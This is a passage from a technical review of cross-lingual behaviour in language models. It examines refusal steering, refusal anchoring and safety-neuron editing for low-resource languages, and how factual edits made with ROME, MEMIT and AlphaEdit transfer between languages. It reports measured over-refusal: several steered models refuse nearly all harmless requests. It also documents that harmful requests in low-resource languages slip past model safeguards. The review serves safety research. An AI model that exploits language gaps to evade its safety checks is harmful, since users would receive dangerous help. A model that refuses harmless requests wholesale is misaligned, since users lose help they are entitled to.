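Ivanova reports this test only for harmful requests, so some of the improvement may come from a general reluctance to answer. The results also come from one model, with no comparison to a random vector.

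### Why similar directions can produce different behaviour

Suppose a model refuses any request that scores at least 5 along the refusal direction. In English, harmful requests score 8 and harmless ones score 0. In another language, harmful requests score 2 and harmless ones score −1. The refusal vectors for the two languages have a cosine similarity of 1, but the model refuses harmful requests only in English.

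Adding 4 along this direction in the second language would raise the scores to 6 and 3, and the model would refuse only the harmful requests. Adding 7 would raise them to 9 and 6, and the model would refuse everything. The right strength therefore depends on both the direction and the language's scores before steering, much as sentiment steering depended on the vector's length.

Aziz and colleagues found this kind of shift in all three of their models. Harmful requests in low-resource languages scored lower along a direction computed from the ten high-resource languages, and in Qwen, refusal of these requests peaked at a larger addition of the direction. But a randomly chosen harmful request still scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85 per cent of the time in most languages, including several where the model seldom refused.

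*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that harmful requests in these languages connect only weakly to the model's English representation of safety. The two findings are compatible. In the example above, harmful requests in the second language score far below English ones, but a classifier could still separate them perfectly from harmless ones.

Dissimilar directions can also produce similar behaviour. At the layer Ivanova used, the Bashkir refusal vector was almost at right angles to the English one (cosine similarity of about −0.01), yet adding the English vector halved the number of harmful answers in Bashkir. The cosine similarity compares activations that English and Bashkir requests produce without steering. The effect of steering depends on how later layers respond to the added vector, and they may respond to an English refusal signal that Bashkir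 requests rarely trigger.

The choice of layer matters too. The Bashkir vector was most similar to the English one in layers 35 to 40, while Ivanova compared them at layer 30. More than one direction may work, since *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) reports that several distinct directions can control safety refusals about equally well.

### Refusal anchoring in four African languages

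Adding a fixed vector pushes every request towards refusal, including those that the model would have refused anyway. Faruna (2026), in *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, instead sets a minimum. It works like the activation capping described earlier, but in the refusal direction:

h becomes h + max(0, α − h · v)v

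Here v is an English refusal vector of length 1, computed from 100 harmful and 50 harmless requests. If α is 25, an activation with a component of 10 along v has that component raised to 25, while one with a component of 30 is unchanged. The method needs no text in the target language and no retraining.

Faruna tested it on four models in Igala, Igbo, Hausa and Yoruba, with Swahili and Arabic for comparison. Each language usually had 100 harmful and 50 harmless requests. The recovery rate is the increase in refusals as a share of all harmful requests. Llama-3.1-70B had the best results, with recovery rates of 100 per cent in Yoruba and Igala, 99 in Igbo and 96 in Hausa. In Mistral-7B, the rate was 75 per cent in Igala and 25 in Yoruba.

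These rates are hard to interpret without the refusal rates for harmless requests. On Llama-3-8B, the recovery rate in Igala was 81 per cent, but the steered model also refused every harmless request. It refused every harmless request in Igbo, Yoruba and Swahili too, and 98 per cent of them in Hausa, so it was no longer distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. Faruna didn't measure refusals of harmless requests on the 70-billion-parameter model, so the near-perfect recovery rates there might also reflect indiscriminate refusal.

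Qwen2.5-7B shows how much the cost varies between languages. These are the percentages of requests it refused at the highest strength:

| Language | Harmful, unsteered | Harmful, steered | Harmless, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Igala | 2 | 51 | 6 |
| Igbo | 22 | 60 | 10 |
| Yoruba | 1 | 36 | 24 |
| Hausa | 4 | 55 | 50 |
| Swahili | 2 | 13 | 12 |
| Arabic | 11 | 1 | 0 |

Hausa has the highest recovery rate in the table, at 51 per cent, but the steered model refuses harmless requests in Hausa almost as often as harmful ones. Igala has nearly the same recovery rate, with far fewer refusals of harmless requests. Faruna's abstract reports that Qwen and Mistral refuse under 8 per cent of harmless requests, which is true for Igala but not for most other languages in the table.

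Faruna read 128 outputs and found that the apparent refusals from the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were mostly statements that the model didn't know the language, rather than judgements about harm. In the 70-billion-parameter model, 92 per cent of the apparent refusals in Yoruba and 84 per cent in Igala were genuine.

Faruna proposes that anchoring works if the unsteered model refuses between 10 and 65 per cent of harmful requests, and fails otherwise. The results don't fit the lower limit. Before steering, Qwen refused 2 per cent of harmful requests in Igala and 4 per cent in Hausa, where recovery was highest, and a recovery rate of 100 per cent is possible only if the model refused nothing at first.

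In Llama-3-8B, the similarity between a language's average activation for harmful requests and the English average may be a better predictor. Faruna also tried replacing the refusal vector in this model with a single feature from a sparse autoencoder. Recovery was 70 per cent in Igbo, 62 in Igala and 53 in Hausa, the three languages most similar to English on this measure, but 20 per cent in Swahili and 6 in Yoruba, which were among the least similar. The single feature changed the model's output probabilities much less than the full vector did. Faruna infers that the feature does not make the model refuse harmless requests, but did not count such refusals.

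Faruna concludes that English vectors fail in Arabic on every model because the models represent safety differently in Arabic. Steering did reduce Arabic refusals in Qwen. But for Llama-3-8B, Faruna reports a gain of 21 points from a starting rate of 90 per cent, which would give an impossible refusal rate of 111 per cent. Arabic was also one of the 14 languages in which the refusal direction had seemed to be shared, so the failure needs replication.

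The tests of general ability are limited as well. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell by 0.98 points in Mistral and by at most 0.35 in the other two models tested. However, Faruna measured Mistral's accuracy at a steering strength of 2, while its refusal results come from a strength of 25. Faruna reports no scores for the 70-billion-parameter model under steering.

### Steering only when a request looks harmful

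One way to avoid refusing everything is to decide separately for each request. Aziz and colleagues trained a classifier on high-resource languages to recognise harmful requests from the model's activations. Their method adds the refusal vector if the classifier labels a request harmful, and steers away from refusal otherwise. To correct for the shifted scores, they reset the classifier's threshold for each target language using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples.

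They compared it with two earlier methods, CAST and AdaSteer, which also adapt their steering to the request. The averages below cover three models and six low-resource languages, in per cent:

| Method | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 43.9 | 9.9 | 34.0 |
| New method, no target-language examples | 54.5 | 10.1 | 44.4 |
| New method, 64 target-language examples | 67.2 | 12.7 | 54.5 |
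| CAST, same data | 51.9 | 18.3 | 33.6 |
| AdaSteer, same data | 59.6 | 52.8 | 6.8 |

Measured by the difference between the two refusal rates, CAST did no better than the unsteered model, and AdaSteer did much worse. Both would look like improvements if we counted only harmful requests.

Transfer failed in Llama, which the averages do not show. Without target-language examples, the new method reduced Llama's difference from 26.6 to 19.0 points; with the 64 examples, it rose to 41.5. Qwen and Gemma improved even without the examples. Steering raised average scores on a multilingual version of MMLU by less than one point.

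Gemma and Qwen still answered some harmful requests, but for different reasons. In Gemma, the classifier had mislabelled 94 per cent of these requests as harmless, so a better classifier would help. In Qwen, the classifier had correctly labelled 68 per cent as harmful, and the model answered them even with the refusal vector added. That weakens the claim in the paper's title, at least for Qwen, because recognising harm and adding the vector weren't enough to make it refuse. Yoruba remained difficult in Qwen because the steered model refused 48.6 per cent of harmless requests, as well as 87.2 per cent of harmful ones.

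### Amplifying and editing safety neurons

Other researchers look for the individual neurons involved in refusal. For each language, *Who Transfers Safety?* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) selected "safety neurons", which mattered more for harmful requests than for ordinary ones. Fewer than 0.3 per cent of all neurons were safety neurons in both English and another language. The model behaved more safely in languages that shared more safety neurons with English.

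To increase this overlap, they translated 802 harmful requests and their refusals into several languages and trained the model on the parallel text, updating only its English safety neurons. In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to connected groups of neurons in successive layers and compared the two approaches on Gemma-2-9B, using the MultiJail set of harmful requests in English, Chinese, Korean, Bengali and Swahili. The original model complied with 12.3 per cent of the requests on average. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced this to 11.2 per cent, training the shared neurons to 3.3 per cent, and training the connected groups to 2.3 per cent.

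These improvements are large, but they don't show that English training alone carries over to other languages, because Zhang and colleagues trained on text in those languages. Their training examples also all end in refusals, which could teach a model to refuse too much, and tests of maths or general knowledge wouldn't reveal that.

Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, first tried a simpler method, multiplying the activations of English safety neurons by a number greater than 1. This reduced harmful answers in several languages, but by very different amounts. They measured the overlap between two languages by dividing the number of safety neurons they share by the total number of distinct safety neurons across both. If each language has 100 and they share 50, the overlap is 50/150, or one third. Low-resource languages tended to overlap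 less, and Liang and colleagues argue that when overlap is low, amplification strengthens a mismatched pattern without correcting it.

They therefore calculated a change Δ to the weights feeding the safety neurons, choosing the one that minimises:

‖XΔ − D‖² + γ‖ZΔ‖² + λ‖Δ‖²

X contains the inputs that harmful requests in low-resource languages produce at that layer, and D is the change needed to match the resulting activations to the English pattern. The first term pushes the edit to produce this change. Z contains the inputs from harmless requests, so the second term discourages changes to their activations, and the third keeps the edit small. γ and λ set the balance among the three terms. Like ROME's edits, the solution comes from a formula, without training. The target pattern comes from English, but the calculation also requires harmful requests in the languages to be corrected.

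They tested the edit on 313 harmful requests per language. These are the numbers of unsafe answers before and after:

| Language | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 16 → 3 | 6 → 4 |
| Japanese | 39 → 9 | 79 → 34 |
| Hebrew | 48 → 24 | 39 → 46 |
| Bengali | 98 → 60 | 110 → 65 |

The edit helped in most cases, but Bengali remained far less safe than English, and Hebrew got slightly worse in Llama. Combining the edit with a training method called MPO lowered Qwen's Bengali count to 11, compared with 25 for MPO alone. Maths and general-knowledge scores fell by less than half a point in both models, but by more than two points in some others. Liang and colleagues didn't measure refusal of harmless requests.

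Changing safety neurons can also affect the language a model writes in. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) reports that some models represent safety and language largely separately, while others entangle the two, so that editing one disturbs the other. Refusal is shared across languages mainly in models that keep them separate. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) gives an example of this separation. Steering Llama's Spanish refusal towards English changed the language but kept the refusal. The paper takes this as a sign that English safety training generalises to other languages. This conclusion is too strong, because the model had already refused in Spanish, and the experiment doesn't show whether it would recognise a harmful request in a language it knows less well.

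### Translated requests and local standards

Most of these tests use requests translated from English, often by machine. A bad translation can make a harmful request harmless or meaningless, and answering such a request isn't a safety failure. Koyejo found little correlation between overall translation quality and the safety gap for particular requests, but native speakers confirmed that severe mistranslations caused some of the largest gaps. Ivanova used knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi to check the new translations, and was least confident about Bashkir, one of the two languages where steering worked worst.

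Automatic judges add another source of error. Aziz and colleagues' judge matched human labels on 92.5 per cent of 600 answers, and it mistook other answers for refusals more often than it missed real refusals. Refusal rates may therefore be slightly too high for both kinds of request.

Even when a request is translated perfectly, whether it deserves refusal may depend on the country. A leaflet insulting the king would be legal in Britain but could lead to prison in Thailand. People may disagree about whether a model should help write it in Thai, but an English refusal vector contains no information about this legal difference. The vector may also miss local slurs, scams or euphemisms that never appeared in English safety training.

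*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* compared literal translations with versions adapted to local culture. The model represented the two versions similarly within each language, and both were far from its English representation of safety. This suggests that more natural wording alone wouldn't close the gap.

Aziz and colleagues also tested their classifiers on IndoSafety, a set of requests designed around Indonesian languages and culture. Scores are the average of accuracy on harmful and harmless requests, so guessing scores 50 per cent. Their best classifier for Gemma scored 90 per cent, compared with 93 per cent on MultiJail. The best for Llama scored only 71 per cent, so classifier-based steering that works well for Gemma in these languages may often steer Llama the wrong way.

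## What happens to a fact edited in one language when it is asked about in another

Facts make a cleaner test of transfer than refusals, because the right answer in Chinese is the translation of the right answer in English. A researcher edits a fact in the source language and asks about it in the target language. The researcher then needs to compare the answer with those from the unedited model and from a model edited directly in the target language.

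Since 2022, researchers have mostly found that edits made in one language by changing a model's weights transfer poorly to other languages. When the two languages use different scripts and the model has to write out the new answer, it typically gives that answer for about a tenth of the edited facts or fewer. Scores on some benchmarks are much higher, but an unedited model would probably get most of those scores too.

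### The early benchmarks

Xu, Hou and colleagues (2022) first defined the task in *Language Anisotropic Cross-Lingual Model Editing*. They use "language anisotropy" for a multilingual model's tendency to use somewhat different weights for different languages, which could make an English edit miss the weights that matter in Chinese. They edited mBERT, an older model that fills in missing words, in English and tested the edits in 53 languages. To make the edits, they used auxiliary networks that learn to turn a correction into a weight change. Edits made with one of these networks, MEND, produced the intended answer in 25 per cent of tests when it had trained only on English, and in 99.6 per cent when it had trained on matching sentences in all 53 languages.

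A lenient scoring rule inflates that success. Xu and colleagues accepted the new answer in the edit's original spelling, because many names have no established translation. After an English edit about Messi's club, the model could complete the Chinese sentence with the club's English name and be marked correct. Another editor, Editable Training, updated 99.8 per cent of the answers but left only 24 per cent of unrelated answers unchanged. Editors trained only on English scored much higher, at 70 to 85 per cent, on a task with three possible answers, but the unedited model may already have answered that task correctly in some of the languages.

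Beniwal and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Editing in Multilingual Language Models*, ran similar tests on mBERT and a related model, XLM-RoBERTa, in languages with Latin and Indic scripts. By then Wang and colleagues had moved the test to models that write text. They took 1,037 test questions from an English dataset, ZsRE, and had GPT-4 translate them into Chinese. The table shows how often four models gave the exact new answer to reworded questions after edits with MEMIT, in per cent:

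| Model | English edit, asked in English | English edit, asked in Chinese | Chinese edit, asked in Chinese | Chinese edit, asked in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-LLaMA-Plus-7B | 82.0 | 6.8 | 39.3 | 9.0 |
| Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B | 61.4 | 4.0 | 13.3 | 2.1 |
| Baichuan-7B | 49.7 | 2.5 | 14.8 | 5.6 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 73.2 | 11.1 | 88.5 | 1.4 |

The gap between same-language and cross-language results is clearest in Baichuan2-7B, where edits made in Chinese almost always worked when tested in Chinese, but edits made in English rarely did. Neither direction of transfer is consistently better.

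Wang and colleagues concluded that edits work better in English and attributed this to the models' stronger English. They relied on the scores for the edited questions themselves, which look wrong for Chinese edits. After Chinese edits, Baichuan2-7B reportedly answered 19 per cent of the edited questions correctly but 88.5 per cent of their rewordings. A rewording can hardly be that much easier than the question used to make the edit. On the rewordings, English edits worked better in three of the models, while Chinese edits worked better in Baichuan2-7B, the strongest of the four.

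Later studies cover a wider range of languages and questions. *MLaKE* (Wei, Deng and colleagues, 2024) draws its facts from Wikipedia, but its questions are not the same in every language, so differences in scores between languages may come from the facts. *BMIKE-53* (Nie, Shao and colleagues, 2025) covers 53 languages and studies edits made through examples in the prompt. The survey *Editing Across Languages* (Durrani, Mousi and Dalvi, 2025) documents the same transfer gap across this literature.

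### One answer, three scores

Later benchmarks define success differently, and the choice of definition can matter more than the choice of editor. Hu and colleagues' dataset, CLM-Bench, includes the fact that the main economic form in medieval Europe was the manorial economy. The edit changes this to "industrial manufacturing", which in Chinese is two words of two characters each. Suppose that after an edit in English, the model is asked the question in Chinese and gives the new answer a probability of 2 per cent, the old answer 1 per cent, and "farming" 40 per cent.

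If the model answers freely and has to match the new answer exactly, it writes "farming" and fails. If the new answer only has to be more probable than the old one, the same model passes. Token accuracy, the share of the new answer's tokens that the model predicts correctly, falls somewhere in between. When researchers compute it, they often give the model the earlier tokens of the answer. A model given the first character of "industrial" or "manufacturing" can easily guess the second. It would then score 50 per cent, and so might a model that had never been edited.

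F1 scores are similarly inflated, and Wang and colleagues' results show roughly by how much. After English edits with KN, an editor that failed completely on Baichuan2-7B, the model gave no exact answers to the Chinese rewordings but still scored 20 on F1. After edits with MEMIT, it scored 32 on F1. Subtracting the 20 points leaves 12, close to MEMIT's exact-match score of 11.

### Facts written first in Chinese

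Hu and colleagues published CLM-Bench in January 2026 because they distrusted benchmarks translated from English. Human and machine translations can both contain errors, and Wang and colleagues' translators had to correct about 6 per cent of GPT-4's test translations. Even a correct translation can sound unnatural. The choice of facts is probably a bigger problem. A dataset written in English contains many obscure foreign people and places and few of the names that matter to Chinese readers. If a model barely recognises the Chinese name of a minor American politician, an English edit about that politician will fail in Chinese, but that failure is weak evidence about facts the model knows well in both languages.

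To avoid this, Hu and colleagues had the model DeepSeek-R1 write facts in Chinese along with English versions. Human reviewers then removed duplicates and corrected or discarded poor entries, leaving 1,010 of about 1,100 facts. The remaining facts cover 24 domains, and the largest, Chinese literature, makes up 10.1 per cent.

The dataset is less purely Chinese than this suggests. Hu and colleagues deliberately chose domains that are well represented in both languages, including medieval Europe, and the questions about unrelated facts still come from ZsRE. They did not run the same editors on a translated dataset, so their results don't show how much translation distorts the scores. But edits transfer poorly on their facts as well as on Wang and colleagues' translated ones, so bad translation is unlikely to be the main reason.

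These are the token accuracies for Llama-3-8B after 1,000 edits, in per cent:

| Editor | Language of the edit | Asked in Chinese | Asked in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | Chinese | 63.21 | 19.55 |
| MEMIT | English | 44.42 | 75.47 |
| PMET | Chinese | 41.83 | 19.50 |
| PMET | English | 43.15 | 19.60 |

Scores for the unedited model are missing, but PMET's nearly constant scores, about 43 in Chinese and 20 in English, can again serve as a baseline. Compared with that baseline, MEMIT's English edits added 56 points in English and about 1 in Chinese, while its Chinese edits added 20 points in Chinese and nothing in English.

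PMET is an imperfect stand-in for the unedited model, since its Chinese edits changed about 30 per cent of answers to unrelated Chinese questions. But other results support the same conclusion. With 10, 100 or 1,000 MEMIT edits, the score in the unedited language stayed between 43 and 45 for Chinese questions and between 18 and 21 for English ones. When Hu and colleagues edited higher layers, the score for English edits rose from 75 to 85 per cent in English but stayed at 44 in Chinese. If the edits were carrying over, the Chinese score should have risen too.

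Hu and colleagues also report a transfer score, which matches the lower of an edit's two accuracies divided by the higher. With MEMIT, neither English nor Chinese edits carried over to any meaningful extent, although their transfer scores are 59 and 31 per cent. English edits score higher mainly because Chinese answers are easier to get partly right without any edit. The highest transfer score in the table, 99 per cent, is for AlphaEdit's Chinese edits of Qwen2-7B, after which the model's accuracy was 17 per cent in both languages. After MEMIT edits in either language, the same model was more accurate than that even in the other language.

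Comparing with a native edit can be just as misleading if the native edit damages the model. On Chinese questions, Mistral-7B scored 34 per cent after English edits with MEMIT and only 7 per cent after Chinese ones. The gap arose because the Chinese edits had badly damaged the model's Chinese, not because the English edits transferred especially well. Only 12 per cent of its unrelated Chinese answers stayed the same after the Chinese edits, compared with 55 per cent after the English edits.

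Hu and colleagues conclude that edits in the two languages are independent. They find that the weight changes point in almost unrelated directions, and that editing in both languages at once has roughly the combined effect of the two separate edits.

### Ranking the new answer above the old one

Verma and colleagues instead counted how often Llama-3.1-8B, edited in English, gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one. These are the percentages for CounterFact, in which every new answer is false:

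| Editor | English | German | Hindi | Urdu | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 50.8 | 72.6 | 49.6 | 46.7 | 33.6 |
| MEMIT | 5.2 | 13.0 | 7.1 | 8.7 | 0.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 97.0 | 89.6 | 58.7 | 54.1 | 57.9 |

With ROME, English edits worked better in German than in English. The same happened on ZsRE, where ROME scored 83 per cent in German and 76 in English. The score measures the model's preference after the edit, not how much the edit changed it. A model that knew nothing about a fact would prefer the false answer about half the time even without an edit. Llama knows more facts in English than in German, so before the edit it probably preferred the true answer more strongly in English, and the edit had more to overcome.

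Verma and colleagues also measured how much each edit changed the odds of the new answer against the old one. ROME multiplied these odds by a geometric average of about 1.5 in German and 1.3 in English, so the real difference between the two languages is much smaller than the difference between their scores of 73 and 51 per cent. In Hindi, Urdu and Chinese, ROME slightly lowered the odds, so its scores of 34 to 50 per cent there are not evidence of transfer.

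MEMIT made the new answer less likely even in English, dividing its odds by about 900. The settings must be partly responsible, since MEMIT worked well on a closely related model in CLM-Bench. AlphaEdit, by contrast, is the best editor in Verma and colleagues' table, where it made 50 edits at a time, but after 1,000 Chinese edits in CLM-Bench, Llama-3-8B scored 2 per cent in Chinese and 4 per cent in English. A ranking of editors from one benchmark may not hold in another.

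AlphaEdit's results in Verma and colleagues' experiment are the most useful, because the edits clearly worked in English. The last two columns show how much the edit multiplied the odds of the new answer:

| Language of the question | New answer preferred after English edit (%) | Odds after English edit | Odds after edit in the same language |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 97.0 | × 2,600 | × 2,600 |
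| German | 89.6 | × 102 | × 8.0 |
| Hindi | 58.7 | × 1.3 | × 2.3 |
| Urdu | 54.1 | × 1.2 | × 2.0 |
| Chinese | 57.9 | × 1.2 | × 3.3 |

English edits carried over strongly to German but barely at all to the other three languages. The score of 58 per cent in Chinese doesn't mean that the edits had more than half of their English effect, because a failed edit can score about as high. When Verma and colleagues applied MEMIT to later layers, the model preferred the new answer for 1.5 per cent of the facts in English but 57.5 per cent in Hindi, even though the odds in Hindi had hardly changed on average.

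We can't work out the unedited model's score exactly from these figures. With MEMIT at another set of layers, the average change in Hindi was just as small but the score was 35 per cent, so the averages probably include increases and decreases that cancel out. Publishing the pre-edit scores would easily settle this.

Edits made in the language being tested are a weak baseline here too. English edits shifted German answers much more than German edits did, and German, Hindi, Urdu and Chinese edits all had modest effects in their own languages. Verma and colleagues chose AlphaEdit's layers by testing English edits, which may have put the other languages at a disadvantage.

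### Knowing a fact twice

A model that answers a question correctly in both English and Russian might store the fact once and use it in both languages, or it might have learned the fact separately from English and Russian text. Correct answers alone can't distinguish these two cases, but editing the fact in English might. If the model stores the fact only once, the edit should also change the Russian answer.

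Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues (2024) used editing as a measuring tool in *Beneath the Surface of Consistency*. Their dataset has about 35,000 facts in 13 languages. They tested several 7-billion-parameter models, including the multilingual BLOOM, the Chinese–English Qwen, and Llama 2 and Mistral, which were trained mainly on English.

For each language, the researchers picked 500 facts that a model answered correctly and edited each one to a plausible falsehood, such as a different birthplace for Alan Turing. They then asked about each fact in all 13 languages and required an exact answer. They measured transfer only for edits that had worked in their own language, so failed edits weren't counted as failures of transfer. An unedited model would also rarely give the chosen false answer, so partial credit and lucky guesses are much less of a concern than in CLM-Bench.

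The models often recalled a fact in two languages even though an edit made in one did not transfer to the other. When BLOOM recalled a fact in one language, it also recalled it in a language with a different script 36 per cent of the time on average. Edits transferred between scripts only 8.4 per cent of the time, which was the highest rate among the models. Most of the models recalled many of the same facts in Chinese, Japanese, Hebrew and Arabic, but edits seldom transferred between these languages.

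This doesn't quite prove that the models store such facts separately. As in the Honkai example, an edit can miss a shared fact because the edit is tied to one language's spelling or because the languages share the fact in layers that the editing method doesn't change. Ifergan and colleagues acknowledge that other ways of changing an answer might generalise differently. But their results with MEMIT, ROME and fine-tuning correlated at 0.87, so the pattern isn't specific to one method.

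Poor sharing has a cost even if nobody edits the model. On average, the models knew 42.5 per cent of the facts in at least one language, 27.6 per cent in their best language and 11.8 per cent in a typical one. If a model could use everything it knew in any language, its best language would improve by about half. (The paper's abstract puts the possible improvement at 150 per cent, apparently because 42.5 is about 150 per cent of 27.6.)

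Further training in a language helped only a little. In a version of Mistral with additional training on Hebrew and English, 90 per cent of Hebrew edits succeeded, but only 10 per cent of them carried over to English. Only 6 per cent of English edits carried over to Hebrew.

### Shared script or related language

Edits transferred most often between languages that share a script. In Mistral, an average of 38 per cent carried over between such languages, for example from French to Italian or from Russian to Bulgarian. Edits transferred more often among Cyrillic languages than between Cyrillic and Latin ones, even though the models' knowledge overlapped more across the two scripts.

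Some of the transfer between languages may come from shared spelling. "Alan Turing" is the same string in English, French, Italian and Spanish, so the model receives the same tokens for the name and probably computes a similar key. A new answer such as "Madrid" is also spelled the same in all four languages. An edit could therefore carry over from French to Italian even if the model has no concept of Turing independent of spelling. A researcher could test this by comparing how well edits transfer for names that are the same in both languages and for names that differ, such as London, which is "Londres" in French and "Londra" in Italian.

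Languages with the same script also tend to be related, so their grammar and vocabulary might matter more than their script. Verma and colleagues describe the decline from German to Urdu and Chinese as an effect of linguistic distance. Hindi and Urdu help separate the two explanations because they have nearly the same grammar and much the same everyday vocabulary, but Hindi uses the Devanagari script and Urdu a form of the Arabic one.

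With ROME on Llama-3.1-8B, a Hindi edit multiplied the odds of the new answer by 2.1 in Hindi and by 1.07 in Urdu. An Urdu edit multiplied them by 3.1 in Urdu and by 1.08 in Hindi. Results on Gemma-3-4B were similar. Hindi and Urdu share most of their grammar but use different scripts, so this weak transfer favours script over grammar as the explanation. AlphaEdit's Hindi edits moved Urdu answers in Llama almost as far as Hindi ones, but its Chinese edits moved Urdu answers just as far, so this transfer had little to do with how close Hindi and Urdu are.

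A shared script can't fully explain transfer, though. In BLOOM, 28 per cent of Italian edits carried over to Hindi. Ifergan and colleagues also found fairly high transfer between Hindi and Bengali in BLOOM and Mistral. They treat the two languages as sharing a script, but Bengali has its own, so identical characters can't explain that result. The models that showed this transfer were the ones that performed well in both languages. An edit may transfer only if the two languages share a spelling or the model is proficient enough in both to connect the two names.

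### Which direction works better

Ifergan and colleagues report that knowledge transfers more easily from Cyrillic-script languages to Latin-script ones than the other way. A fact that a model knows in a Cyrillic-script language has a 40 to 60 per cent chance of being known in a Latin-script one, compared with 10 to 20 per cent in the reverse direction. They suggest that the larger amount of Latin-script training text leads to more robust representations.

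These percentages would differ even if no knowledge passed between the languages. Suppose a model knows 400 facts in English and 100 in Russian, with 50 in common. Those 50 are half of the facts it knows in Russian but only 12.5 per cent of those it knows in English.

Edits avoid this problem, because researchers can make the same edit in each language. For Gemma-3-4B, Verma and colleagues' results with ROME on CounterFact show a consistent difference. The table gives the factor by which an edit multiplied the odds of the new answer:

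| Other language | Edited in that language, asked in English | Edited in English, asked in that language |
|---|---|---|
| German | 8.1 | 1.9 |
| Hindi | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Urdu | 1.12 | 1.04 |
| Chinese | 2.3 | 1.03 |

In all four cases, an edit made in the other language affected English more than an English edit affected that language, and the same was true on ZsRE. The difference is large for Chinese, where Chinese edits clearly changed the English answers but English edits left the Chinese answers almost unchanged. CLM-Bench's transfer scores seemed to show the opposite for Llama-3-8B.

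One reason may be that English answers are easier to move. In Gemma, an English edit multiplied the odds in English by about 13, while Hindi and Urdu edits had much smaller effects in their own languages. When the logarithm of each factor is divided by that of the native edit in the language of the question, transfer into English is no longer stronger than transfer out of it for Hindi and Urdu on CounterFact, though it still is for German and Chinese. In Llama-3.1-8B, ROME edits had practically no effect between English and either Hindi or Urdu, in either direction. The direction of transfer therefore varies between models, so a company that makes its corrections in English can't assume English is the best source language.

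### Questions that depend on an edited fact

People rarely ask for a fact in the same form as the edit. If Messi changes clubs, the answer to "In which country does Messi's club play?" may also change. This is called a multi-hop question because the model has to find the club first and then the country.

In *Cross-Lingual Multi-Hop Knowledge Editing*, Khandelwal, Singh and colleagues (2024) built CROLIN-MQUAKE, a benchmark of multi-hop questions. They took two English datasets, one of invented changes and one of real changes over time, and translated one edit per question into seven other languages. For instance, the edit might give someone's new club in Hindi, while the question that depends on it is in English. After edits with ROME or MEMIT, Llama 2 7B answered correctly less than 5 per cent of the time, averaged over all eight languages.

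Khandelwal and colleagues suggest that edits to the weights may not transfer well between languages and that errors build up over several steps. The build-up of errors could account for nearly all of the failures. In Wang and colleagues' portability tests, ROME and MEMIT edits almost never led to an exact answer, even when the edit and the question were both in English. Readers can't tell from the average over eight languages how much the change of language adds to the failures without the English-only scores for ROME and MEMIT.

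Methods that don't change the model's weights did better. They store the edits in a list, split the question into steps, and look up any edit that seems relevant to each step. Llama 2 using one of these methods, MeLLo-CL, correctly answered 10.6 per cent of the questions about invented changes when the list held all 3,000 edits. It scored only 1.9 per cent on the stricter measure that also checks the intermediate steps, so most of its right answers came from faulty reasoning.

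Script mattered here too, with MeLLo-CL right about 20 per cent of the time when the edits were in a language with Latin script and about 11 per cent otherwise. Swahili, which uses Latin script, did better than Chinese, Russian or Hindi, even though comparatively little Swahili text is available. Khandelwal and colleagues read samples of 30 answers and found that MeLLo-CL looked up the wrong edit in 60 per cent of cases when the edits were in Hindi and about 4 per cent when they were in English. These methods change no weights, so the cause can't be that the edit failed to reach the right ones.

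## Why an edit made in one language misses in another

An edit made in English can fail when the question is asked in Chinese, either because the subject's Chinese key is too different from its English one or because the stored value doesn't help the model write the answer in Chinese. Verma and colleagues used ROME's formula to measure each problem separately.

### How ROME changes a layer

A feed-forward layer contains two matrices. The first, together with a simple non-linear function, turns the vector at the last token of a subject's name into a key, k. The second, W, turns the key into a value, Wk, which the layer adds to the residual stream. In Llama-3.1-8B, a key has 14,336 coordinates and a value has 4,096. Meng, Bau and colleagues proposed this view of W as a lookup table in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) and built ROME on it.

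To edit a fact, ROME computes a key, k₁, for the subject and a value, v₁, that would produce the new answer. It gets k₁ by running the model on the subject's name after each of 50 short random texts and averaging the resulting keys. It finds v₁ by adjusting the layer's output step by step to make the new answer to the English question more probable, while keeping the model's general description of the subject much the same.

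Before the edit, the layer returns Wk₁, so the edit has to add the difference, r₁ = v₁ − Wk₁. This difference is the edit residual. ROME adds the following matrix to W:

ΔW = r₁qᵀ / (q · k₁), where q = C⁻¹k₁

The entry of r₁qᵀ in row i and column j is the i-th coordinate of r₁ times the j-th coordinate of q. The matrix C is the average of kkᵀ over keys k in ordinary text, so it measures how large those keys tend to be in each direction. Verma and colleagues estimated it from about 400,000 tokens of English Wikipedia. Multiplying by its inverse, C⁻¹, shrinks the directions in which ordinary keys are largest, so the edit disturbs other facts as little as possible.

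When the edited layer receives a key k, the new matrix adds this to its output:

ΔWk = r₁ × (q · k) / (q · k₁)

The fraction is 1 for k₁, so the layer returns exactly v₁. The layer also adds r₁ for any other key, but at a different strength.

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced MEMIT in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*. MEMIT spreads many edits over several layers and minimises their total squared error. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes ROME as instead treating the new fact as an equality that must hold exactly. *AlphaEdit* (2024) projects MEMIT's update to remove the directions that existing keys use most.

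### How much of the edit the other language receives

Let k₂ be the key for the subject's name in the target language. The layer adds r₁ to its output for k₂ at this strength:

α = (q · k₂) / (q · k₁)

Two keys can have a high cosine similarity and still have a small α. For example, k₁ = (2, 1) and k₂ = (2, 0) have a cosine similarity of 0.89. Suppose ordinary keys use the first direction heavily, so that C is diagonal with entries 16 and 1. Then q is (2/16, 1), or (0.125, 1), and α is 0.25/1.25 = 0.2. α is small because the two keys mainly share a direction that nearly all keys use, and ROME's edit gives that direction little weight.

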